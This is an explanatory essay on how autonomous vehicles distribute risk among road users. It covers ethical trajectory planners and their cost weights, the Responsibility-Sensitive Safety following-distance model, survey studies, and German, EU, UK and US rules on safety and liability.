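Every driver chooses a speed, a following distance and a position in the lane, and these choices shift risk between people. Few drivers ever have to choose whom to hit. Risk ethics is about when it is acceptable to expose people to a chance of harm, and how to share that risk among them. Its supporters think the moral question about autonomous vehicles mostly concerns ordinary driving, and that a forced choice of whom to hit is just an extreme case of it.

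Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that a utilitarian clearly prefers one certain death to two, but need not prefer a one-half chance of one death over a one-third chance of two. Harm minimisation favours the first risk, with 0.5 expected deaths against 0.67, but someone who cared most about avoiding any death would choose the second.

### Between a lorry and a cyclist

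The law barely regulates where a car drives within its lane, and most lanes are nearly twice as wide as a typical car. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, described a 2014 Google patent in which a driverless car between a large lorry and a small car moves slightly towards the small car, which lowers the overall risk. Goodall asked why the people in the small car should take on more risk because their car is small. Such a habit hardly matters in one driver but could have large effects if every driverless car shared it.

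Goodall treated such choices as risk management, which adds up expected benefits as well as expected harms. He thought the problem was solvable because other fields, such as organ donation, already handle comparable risks and benefits reasonably. But he thought the sum misses much of what matters morally, because two manoeuvres with the same total can endanger different people.

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) illustrates this with a vehicle passing between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. The table uses invented figures, given per million passes. In it, each collision harms only the cyclist, with a severity of 0.8, or only the vehicle's passenger, with a severity of 0.5.

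| Position | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with lorry | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of lane | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Nearer the lorry | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The collision rate is three per million passes whether or not the vehicle moves over, so software designed only to avoid collisions would rate the two options equally. Moving over lowers the total risk but doubles the passenger's. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, had already asked whether a vehicle should expose its passengers to a small risk to spare other people an equal or greater one. The vehicle could also wait behind the cyclist, which would endanger almost nobody but take longer.

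### A planner that counts everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, described software that makes these trade-offs explicitly. The journal Nature Machine Intelligence published the paper in February 2023. The planner works in four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk to every road user on each one.
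2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a fixed ceiling, the maximum acceptable risk, drops to a lower level.
3. It scores the paths in the highest level that contains any. For fully valid paths, the cost function adds up risk, discomfort and lost time. For the rest, only risk counts.
4. The vehicle starts along the path with the lowest cost, and the planner begins again at the next time step.

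The ceiling alone can determine whether the vehicle overtakes. If passing a cyclist would exceed the ceiling and staying behind would not, the vehicle stays behind, however much time passing would save.

To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and a normal distribution of positions around it. The planner then works out how likely the vehicle is to touch them at each moment. The harm estimate starts from how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed:

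speed change for A = mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B) × √(a² + b² − 2ab cos α)

Here a and b are the speeds of the two road users and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 15. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms. The cyclist's speed changes by 33 kilometres an hour and the car's by 2. If a 15,000-kilogram lorry hit the car with the same difference in speed, the car's speed would change by 32 and the lorry's by 3.

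A second formula converts the speed change into a harm between 0 and 1:

harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × speed change − c₂))

The constants come from American crash records, and c₂ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The result approximates the probability of a serious injury or worse. People in vehicles have one set of constants, and pedestrians and cyclists have another. The model leaves out age and gender, and its designers declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. A road user's risk on a path is the highest value of collision probability times harm at any moment along it.

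With n road users, risks R₁ to Rₙ and harms H₁ to Hₙ, four terms make up the risk part of the cost:

- Total risk: T = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n
- Equality: E = the sum of the differences in risk between every pair of road users ÷ the number of pairs
- Worst-off protection: W = (the greatest H)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- Responsibility: F = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, where each r is at least 0 and less than 1

risk cost = w₁ × T + w₂ × E + w₃ × W − w₁ × F

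The worst-off term resembles the maximin rule that Leben defended, but it uses the greatest harm and ignores how likely that harm is. This matters in ordinary driving, where everyone's risk may be around one in a million while the worst possible crash is still terrible. If γ is 1 and the weights are equal, a small difference in the severity of a very unlikely crash can outweigh a large difference in its likelihood. The designers included γ to shrink the term. If the greatest harm is 0.8, γ has to be about 62 to reduce the term to one in a million, so choosing γ is another way of choosing a weight.

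The responsibility term discounts the risk to people who bring danger onto the road. A road user's r rises if they break traffic rules, if they drive a heavy, fast vehicle, or if they had more room to avoid the collision, like a driver who hits the car in front. The term is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road just because they know the car will stop. The designers concede that software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

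As printed in 2022, this term needs a correction, because the planner divides T, but not F, by the number of road users. With five road users and an r of 0.5, each extra unit of risk to a careless pedestrian adds 0.2 to T and 0.5 to F, so the two terms together would reward the vehicle for endangering that pedestrian. The designers gave both terms the same weight to prevent this, so they presumably meant to divide F as well.

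### Equal weights are not neutral

The result for the car rounding the bend depends heavily on the weights. The table uses a simplified cost function that adds together the total risk, the differences in risk between all six pairs of people, and the greatest risk to any one person.

| Option | Total risk | Pairwise differences | Greatest risk | Cost with equal weights | Cost with greatest risk doubled |
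|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.61 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| B: steer into the barrier | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| C: mount the pavement | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.40 | 2.04 | 2.44 |

With equal weights, the car mounts the pavement and puts the bystander at risk. If the engineers double the weight on the greatest risk, the car brakes in its lane and puts the two pedestrians at risk instead. The principles are the same, so the engineers make the moral judgement when they choose the weights.

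The effect of equal weights also depends on how each term is scaled. If the software divides the total by four people and the differences by six pairs, as the Munich planner does, equal weights give 0.65 for A and 0.71 for C, so the car brakes. If it then replaces the greatest risk with the greatest harm, the last term is the same for every option, because somebody could die in each. The other terms add up to 0.35 for A and 0.31 for C, so the car mounts the pavement again.

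The equality term can also make somebody worse off without helping anyone. Suppose that on one path a cyclist's risk is 3 in a million and the passenger's is 1 in a million. The average is 2 and the difference is 2, so the sum is 4. On another path both risks are 3 in a million, so the average is 3, the difference is 0, and the sum is 3. If the paths are otherwise alike, a planner that weights the two terms equally chooses the second path, which triples the passenger's risk without reducing the cyclist's. Philosophers call this levelling down. It can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk, so engineers can avoid it by keeping the weight on equality below that level.

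### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. The standard planner ignored risk, the selfish planner minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and the ethical planner gave equal weight to reducing total risk, spreading risk equally and protecting the worst-off. The simulated road users didn't react to the vehicle, so the researchers left responsibility out.

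Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both exposed every group to less risk than the standard planner did. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner exposed its own vehicle to roughly the same risk and people outside it, particularly pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. IEAI, the Munich ethics institute that funded the work, highlighted this benefit for cyclists in its announcement, *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*.

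The simulated crashes only partly supported the finding. The ethical and selfish planners did similar total harm to pedestrians and cyclists. There were few crashes, so this is weak evidence against the ethical planner. But its advantage over the selfish planner shows up mainly in its own estimates of risk, which it was designed to minimise. In early 2023 the software had run only in simulation, and TUM planned to test it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

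### Where people would put the car

In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 members of the German public about lane position. Each person saw one of 29 pictures of a driverless car between two other road users, and could slide the car to any of 99 positions. Krügel and Uhl told them that a collision was very unlikely, that moving closer to one side made a collision on that side more likely, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a collision.

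On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, accepting a higher chance of a crash in return for a less deadly one. The shift was small. In the fitted trend, an empty car moved about 9 of the 99 steps as the imbalance grew from one passenger on each side to five against one. The car moved 6 or 7 steps when participants imagined themselves inside, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Participants gave a cyclist marginally more room than a car with one passenger. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists may deserve more room because they endanger other people less. Cyclists' frailty can't explain the result, because every collision was fatal.

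This willingness to accept risk contrasts with the 2016 surveys, in which people wanted to ride in cars that protected their passengers. Participants probably understood the risk, since 92% of the 108 people in a follow-up knew that the middle was safest for the car they were in. But the question was hypothetical and the extra danger was tiny, so they had nothing to lose by accepting it. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with participants who lose real money whenever their car crashes.

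The sample was also less representative of the public than it looks. An earlier version of the paper, Krügel and Uhl (2022), reports that 4,104 people took part and that only the 1,807 who answered both comprehension questions correctly were kept. This probably excluded many people who find probabilities confusing, who will also share the road with these cars.

### Learning from recorded traffic

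Li and Okhrin's *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) reuses three of the Munich planner's terms (total risk, equality and worst-off protection) in EthicAR, a system that learns by trial and error. EthicAR chooses a target speed and lane position, and a conventional controller carries them out. It earns points for good driving while keeping a separate penalty, made up of the three terms, below a limit. Li and Okhrin trained it in a simulator on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo's cars. Dangerous moments are rare in such recordings, so the training replayed them more often.

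The points themselves contain moral judgements. The software gets 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting another vehicle. It loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and the same number for leaving the road, even if the road is empty.

Li and Okhrin tested the software on 75 new scenarios. The table gives average risks for the software under the strictest cost limit and for a standard version trained without any risk cost.

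| Training | Risk to own vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Most of the benefit to other people came from counting risk at all. Compared with the standard version, the selfish version cut their risk by 75%, probably because a car that avoids crashes to protect its passengers also avoids hitting other people. The ethical version cut it by 82%. Under two of the three cost limits, the ethical version was also safer for its own passengers, which would weaken the conflict between buyers and everyone else. Under the loosest limit, the selfish version was safer for its passengers, with a risk of 0.025 compared with 0.031 for the ethical version.

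In one scenario, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The standard version tried to squeeze past, while EthicAR stayed behind. However, ethical terms did not guarantee lower risk to others. With a simpler learning method under the same limit, the ethical version put other people at more risk than the selfish one (0.213 against 0.158).

The simulation also made the task easier than real driving. The software always knew where everyone was. The risk estimates used in training were based on the future movements of pedestrians and cyclists in the recordings, with some random error added, whereas a real car has to predict those movements.

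### Risk from the other driver's point of view

A driver who can't see the autonomous vehicle in her blind spot has reason to feel endangered when it cuts in, even if the vehicle's sensors show plenty of room. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) built a planner that estimates its own risk and the risk as every other road user would see it. It can minimise its own risk (the egoistic setting), everyone else's (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective).

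They ran 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merges and on a motorway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic setting and three times each with the collective and altruistic settings, to represent low, moderate and high uncertainty about what the vehicle would do next. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the highest combined risk, because it put the vehicle in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer.

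In one merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and slowed down to take a larger gap further back when they could not. Considerate human drivers do something similar. But the other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed paths, so their drivers' uncertainty could never cause a crash, and the researchers set the level of uncertainty by hand. Part of the reduction is therefore in how dangerous the vehicle would seem to others, which matters but does not by itself mean fewer injuries.

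Tolksdorf and colleagues fault the 2023 planner for treating risk as the same from both sides of a collision. This criticism is only partly right. The planner's harm formula already gives the cyclist a speed change of 33 kilometres an hour and the car 2, but the planner doesn't estimate what the cyclist can see. Tolksdorf and colleagues also report an objection by Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, that the planner's principles can directly oppose each other. The principles of total risk and equality conflict in this way in the levelling-down example.

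### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues did not fix the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. They wanted all road users to agree on them, but also expected that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different values. Geisslinger later took weights from an experiment in which participants judged how to distribute risk. Bicycle Network, a cycling organisation, pointed out in *The bike friendly algorithm arrives politely* (2023) that adjustable settings would let somebody reverse the algorithm and market the most selfish car, which "might sell lots".

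Goodall (2017), in *Risk Management*, noted that US federal regulators asked developers to consider ethics in their 2016 guidelines but dropped the request in 2017, which left any specific standards to industry. In a book reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide.

Krügel and Uhl suggest training the software on the judgements of a representative sample. On one philosophical view, imposing a risk is justified only if the people affected have agreed to it, and they think such training could count as a form of collective agreement. People would also commit in advance to distances they consider right, before they have a reason to drive closer, such as being late for work. But averaging a sample's judgements does not secure the consent of each person at risk. Their own survey covered people aged 18 to 69, which leaves out children and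 the oldest pedestrians. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) adds that the people affected may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently, and an average can hide those differences.

Asking people where the car should drive is probably better than asking them for weights. Hardly anyone could say whether equality deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.6, but most people have a view about how closely a car should pass a bicycle, and engineers can work out the weights from their answers. The maximum acceptable risk is the easiest setting to debate in public, because it is a single limit that a regulator could publish and enforce.

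### How good the estimates need to be

Even a modest error in the estimates can change what the car does. In the example of the lorry and the cyclist, moving towards the lorry is better as long as the severity for the passenger is below 0.8. If the software assumes 0.5 and the true value is 0.9, the car moves over, even though the total risk is 2.6 per million nearer the lorry and 2.5 in the centre.

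Probabilities this small are hard to check. Goodall gives the American average as one crash per driver every 257,000 kilometres, or about a 0.4-in-a-million chance in any 100 metres. At that rate, even Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would produce only about 1,250 crashes, spread over every manoeuvre a car can make. Goodall expected that gathering plausible figures for each kind of situation would take some time. Planners therefore rely on models, and the 2023 planner's model includes only uncertainty about where other people will go and assumes that the sensors have correctly found everyone.

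Better data can also make the distribution less fair. Goodall imagines software that uses past compensation payments in each district to set the car's distance from pedestrians. If poor people had settled for less money, the car would pass closer to pedestrians in poor neighbourhoods, although nobody intended it. Leaving out age, on the other hand, makes the harm model treat an 80-year-old like a 30-year-old, so the car gives the older pedestrian less room than their frailty would justify. Engineers could reduce that error by making the car keep a generous distance from all pedestrians, though trips would take somewhat longer.

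### Slower traffic and displaced risk

A car that accepted no risk would never pull out of a junction, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Any planner has to trade some safety for movement, and Goodall quotes American government values of $9.1 million for preventing a death and $26.44 for an hour of personal travel time. At those rates, waiting 30 seconds behind a cyclist costs one passenger 22 cents, so overtaking is worth it only if the chance of killing the cyclist is below about 1 in 41 million. If five more people are waiting in cars behind, the limit rises to about 1 in 7 million. The calculation allows time saved by other people to justify endangering the cyclist, which is much of what risk ethics objects to.

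Protecting other people need not slow a car much. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the collective setting changed the average distance travelled by between −1.2% and +1.7% compared with the egoistic one. The altruistic setting reduced that distance by up to 11% at T-junctions when other drivers were highly uncertain about the vehicle. These figures cover only the vehicle's own progress. A driver stuck behind a cautious robotaxi may overtake it dangerously, and none of the three simulation studies measured that.

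Giving one group absolute priority is riskier than giving its risk a heavy weight. Goodall describes a car that must always avoid pedestrians. It meets one in a two-lane tunnel, cannot stop, and swerves into the path of an oncoming bus full of passengers. A planner that gave the pedestrian's risk five times the usual weight would still count the people on the bus. If braking had a 50% chance of killing the pedestrian, the planner would score it at 2.5 (0.5 × 5). It would stay in its lane if swerving was expected to kill three people, because swerving would then score 3.

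## Following traffic law and assigning responsibility

Anyone who assigns a weight to a pedestrian's risk has to be able to defend it. Some engineers and lawyers think carmakers can avoid most such choices because legislatures and courts have already made them, over more than a century of working out what road users owe one another. On this view, a vehicle needs no moral theory of its own if it drives lawfully and carefully, and if some person or company is responsible when it doesn't.

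Careful driving is harder to program than obeying a speed limit, which is already a number. Traffic law also relies on the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid injuring other people. Engineers have to decide which distances and times count as "reasonable".

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a way to do this. They worked at Mobileye, a company that supplies driving technology to carmakers, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

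1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take right of way that others haven't given.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

They wanted a model that engineers could check because they thought test driving could never prove a vehicle safe enough. By their figures, human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a vehicle is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting the test again. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that distance.

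The first rule requires a safe following distance, calculated for the worst case, in which the front car brakes suddenly while the rear car is speeding up.

minimum distance = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

- v₁ is the rear car's speed and v₂ is the front car's speed.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
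- B is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the distance it then needs to stop, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The first three terms are 7.5, 0.25 and 32 metres. Subtracting the fourth, 14.06 metres, from their sum gives a minimum following distance of 25.7 metres.

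If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must, within the response time, start braking by at least b and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this never hits a front car that keeps moving forwards and brakes no harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for following distances with a computer-checked proof. RSS has similar rules for sideways movement and junctions. Under RSS, when two cars collide, the one that failed to respond properly is responsible.

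The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the front car can brake at 9 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance is 27.3 metres, and a car following at 25.7 metres could hit it at about 13 kilometres an hour. If regulators allowed for the front car braking arbitrarily hard, the formula would treat it as a stationary object and require 39.8 metres. Few roads could carry normal traffic at that spacing.

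Whoever sets B therefore decides how much danger to accept in return for shorter queues. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says that RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and notes that the difference depends on what a society accepts. RSS still needs value judgements, but it expresses them as a short list of numbers that a government could publish and a court could compare with a car's logs.

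### When a collision is unavoidable

Critics object that RSS doesn't help once a collision is unavoidable. The formal version of the fifth rule requires a car to take evasive action only if some manoeuvre would prevent the collision without violating the car's duties to everyone else. If no such manoeuvre exists, the car continues its normal response, usually braking. RSS doesn't compare the people who might be hit or prioritise a swerve that would turn a fatal impact into a minor one.

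A defender can reply that most forced choices start with an earlier mistake. In the example of the car rounding a bend, the fourth rule would have made the car slow down beforehand so that it could stop within the distance it could see. Engineers would rather prevent a dilemma than solve it. But careful driving can't prevent every dilemma, because a pedestrian may step out at the last moment or another driver may swerve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't guarantee its own safety.

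### Duties that drivers already owe

The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes thinks existing law covers these cases too. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he explains that the work began with Ford's policy of always following the law. He and his collaborators at Ford wondered whether an autonomous vehicle should ever break the law.

In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) treat traffic law, together with court decisions and jury instructions, as a social contract. Courts allow exceptions to the traffic code. A Texas court held that a driver may leave the lane, if prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. A California judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code" on the way to hospital.

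The legal defence behind the California decision is necessity. In Florida, for example, the danger must be real and imminent, the defendant must have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused. D'Amato and colleagues turn this into ranked principles:

1. The vehicle keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
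2. It may break a traffic rule to avoid or soften an imminent collision, but only if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, obeying the rule would do more harm, and nobody else's safety margin suffers.
3. Otherwise it obeys explicit rules. Where a rule calls for judgement, the vehicle may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is reasonable.

In their main example, a pedestrian steps into a two-lane road and the vehicle can't stop in time. If the oncoming lane is empty, the vehicle crosses the double yellow line, passes the pedestrian and returns to its lane. If a car is coming, the vehicle stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

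The planner applies the principles by keeping a margin around the vehicle, which D'Amato and colleagues call the duty of care envelope. It must not choose a path that brings anyone new inside this envelope. D'Amato and colleagues make the envelope smaller than the RSS distance, which guarantees more than the law requires. A planner required to keep the larger distance might reject a swerve that would have saved someone.

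Under these principles, the car on the bend should brake in its lane. Mounting the pavement would put the bystander at risk, and steering into the barrier is also ruled out because the margin applies to objects as well as people. The same would be true with twenty pedestrians in the road.

The principles are stricter than the law they come from. The necessity defence compares harms, but D'Amato and colleagues consider only whether a collision will happen, not how severe it would be. Suppose staying in lane gives a pedestrian a 60% chance of dying, while swerving would force an oncoming driver to brake sharply, with a 1% chance of a minor injury. If the swerve enters the other driver's margin, the principles require the vehicle to stay in its lane, although a human driver who swerved would probably have a good defence in court.

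D'Amato and colleagues accept that their principles won't always produce the best outcome. In return, engineers don't have to weigh one person's worth against another's, and the crash doesn't spread to people who had no part in it. This trade is reasonable, but it is a moral position. It resembles the duty-based view that a car may not move danger onto somebody new, and it is stricter than the position of Thomson, who allowed the bystander to divert the trolley.

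Necessity is also a stronger justification for crossing a yellow line than for choosing a victim. In 1884, an English court rejected it as a defence for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to survive. *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (Santoni de Sio, 2017) examines what English and American cases of this kind imply for programming vehicles to handle unavoidable crashes.

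Outside emergencies, the vehicle would obey speed limits that most human drivers ignore. Gerdes and Thornton (2016) had argued against programming traffic laws as absolute limits, because drivers treat many of them as flexible. The later paper gives a good reason for being strict, which is that a legislature can change how a whole fleet drives by changing the traffic code if driverless cars obey it. But journeys would be slower, and carmakers who think a rule is pointless would have to persuade regulators to change it.

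Traffic law leaves many choices open, such as how much room to give a cyclist within the lane. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) study ordinary situations in which people's interests conflict and no option is clearly best.

### Germany and the European Union

Some governments have written a few moral principles into their rules for driverless vehicles. The German ethics commission's 2017 rules, which were only advisory, opposed distinguishing people by personal features, offsetting victims against one another and sacrificing uninvolved people. The commission also said that nobody could standardise the choice between one life and another in a way that was beyond ethical question.

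Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving, which allows driverless vehicles in approved areas, made part of that advice binding. The vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above everything else and does not weigh lives by personal features. But the act doesn't mention offsetting victims or uninvolved people. A carmaker could not tell from its wording alone which of the three options to choose on the bend, though the constitutional principles behind the commission's advice still apply.

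In 2020, a group of experts advising the European Commission, including Bonnefon, made twenty recommendations. The group wanted driverless vehicles not to leave any category of road user worse off than conventional driving does. It also asked governments to consider when a vehicle might break a traffic rule for safety. The group didn't specify whom a vehicle should protect in a dilemma, but thought the vehicle's behaviour could acceptably follow from the way it distributes risk fairly in ordinary driving.

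The EU's binding 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles repeat the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. They also forbid a vehicle from prioritizing its occupants' lives over those of people outside it, so a carmaker could not adopt a policy of saving the occupants first.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Under the act, a vehicle counts as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human controlling it or watching the road. The government must judge safety using a statement of principles, which must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

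The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, published for consultation on 17 June. Several describe ordinary good driving, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and taking particular care around vulnerable people. The department considers this a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers.

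Britain decided against a numerical safety target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Its driverless fleets are too small to produce enough data, and collision figures become available only after the government has authorised a vehicle. Examiners will assess the vehicle's behaviour instead, as they do in a driving test. This approach is practical, but good behaviour in a test is only indirect evidence about rare crashes.

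The sixth principle, which comes closest to the ethical debate, is that a vehicle should minimise risk to its occupants and others and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. In a hypothetical example, driverless cars cut deaths among car occupants from 100 to 50 but raise deaths among cyclists from 10 to 15. Total deaths fall from 110 to 65, but the cyclists' risk rises by half, so the cars would probably violate the principle.

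The draft doesn't rank its principles, so it doesn't settle whether a car may cross a solid white line to avoid a child. The ranking proposed by D'Amato and colleagues would settle this. If someone must be hit, the draft's only rule about whom to protect is to minimise the potential for harm.

The consultation closed on 9 September. The government expects the full system to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). An earlier act, from 2018, let ministers list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that ministers had not yet listed any.

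### The United States

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, and each state handles licensing, registration and traffic law. Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the federal standards mainly assume a human driver. They cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but no federal standard yet tests how well a driverless car drives.

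NHTSA has begun work on a plan to identify the driving skills autonomous vehicles need and to test them in an objective and repeatable way. The plan is listed in the federal regulatory agenda on an Office of Management and Budget website. The Department of Transportation's national strategy of 3 September 2026 supports the plan, but Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, points out that the strategy creates no binding obligations.

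NHTSA has also been removing obstacles. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that on 30 July the agency let the robotaxi company Zoox operate 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels or pedals for two years under extra supervision. This was the first such exemption for commercial robotaxis.

Congress has not agreed on a national law. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would stop states and cities from banning driverless passenger vehicles, but a House committee left it out of a large transport bill in the spring. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, in a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026). Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners were still urging Democrats to abandon the transport bill in mid-November.

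State and local rules vary widely. In summer 2026, Washington DC still required a driver in every vehicle, while its council considered a permit system. California already had permits, and in April it updated its rules on reporting data and responding to emergencies. A driverless car has no driver to fine, so since July California police have been able to send the company a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule.

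Fischer notes that a traffic violation may also be evidence of a safety defect. This could make lawful driving more important for a robotaxi company than for a human driver. If one car runs a red light because of its software, every car with the same software may do the same, and NHTSA can have the whole fleet recalled.

### Whether anyone is fairly to blame

Rules about driving are only half of the view that law is enough, since someone must also answer for the vehicle. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn may leave a "responsibility gap". Applied to a fatal crash, the argument goes like this:

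1. It is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control.
2. The passenger could not foresee the crash or control the car.
3. The engineers could not foresee what a planner that learned from data would do in that situation.
4. Software cannot deserve blame.
5. So it may be unfair to blame anyone.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Engineers may not foresee a particular crash, but they know some crashes will happen, and their company decides how much to test and where to operate. A company that skips tests is negligent even if it could not have predicted who would be hurt. If everyone took reasonable care and somebody still died, there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true when a healthy driver has a sudden heart attack and crashes.

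A more practical danger is that the person nearest the crash will be blamed. After a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin worried that making manufacturers fully liable could discourage them from building cars that would save lives. They therefore favoured partial liability, which still gives manufacturers a reason to improve their cars. They also doubted that users should have a duty to watch the road and intervene, because people find it hard to stay alert while a machine drives, and such a duty would exclude blind people and others who might benefit most.

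That leaves the people who use the cars. Each user knowingly imposes a small risk on others, and only luck determines whose car kills somebody. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin concluded that users should share responsibility for the risk through a tax or compulsory insurance, and that nobody should bear the whole cost of one crash. If a million users had 20 serious crashes a year, each costing €2 million, every user would pay €40 a year instead of 20 users owing €2 million each.

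An insurance pool funded by users is a fair way to pay victims, but it doesn't give a bereaved family an explanation or an apology. Carmakers may become less careful if the pool always pays, so insurers need to be able to recover money from a maker whose software was defective. The case for sharing costs among users is less direct for robotaxis, because passengers don't own the car. The company would buy the insurance and pass the cost on in fares.

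### How the law divides liability

Existing laws combine compulsory insurance with claims against manufacturers. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is liable for injuries it causes, even if they are not at fault. For crashes in autonomous mode, the limit on compensation for deaths and injuries is €10 million, twice the usual amount. The keeper's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2021 act also requires a human technical supervisor, who can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre.

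The UK's 2018 act takes a similar approach. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was at fault. The 2024 act adds duties for three parties:

- The authorised self-driving entity, usually the maker or software developer, must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test.
- A licensed operator deals with problems on journeys where nobody on board could take over.
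- A user-in-charge, who sits in the vehicle and may have to take over, is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself, but is responsible again after taking over.

The 2024 act also makes it a crime for the entity or the operator to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This partly answers the complaint that nobody is to blame, because prosecutors only have to show that the company misled regulators about safety, not that an executive foresaw the crash.

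In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. An injured person can sue a company for negligence or for selling a defective product. Robotaxi companies often develop the driving software and run the fleet, so there are few others to whom they can shift liability. When a crash involves driver assistance, the victim usually sues the human driver first.

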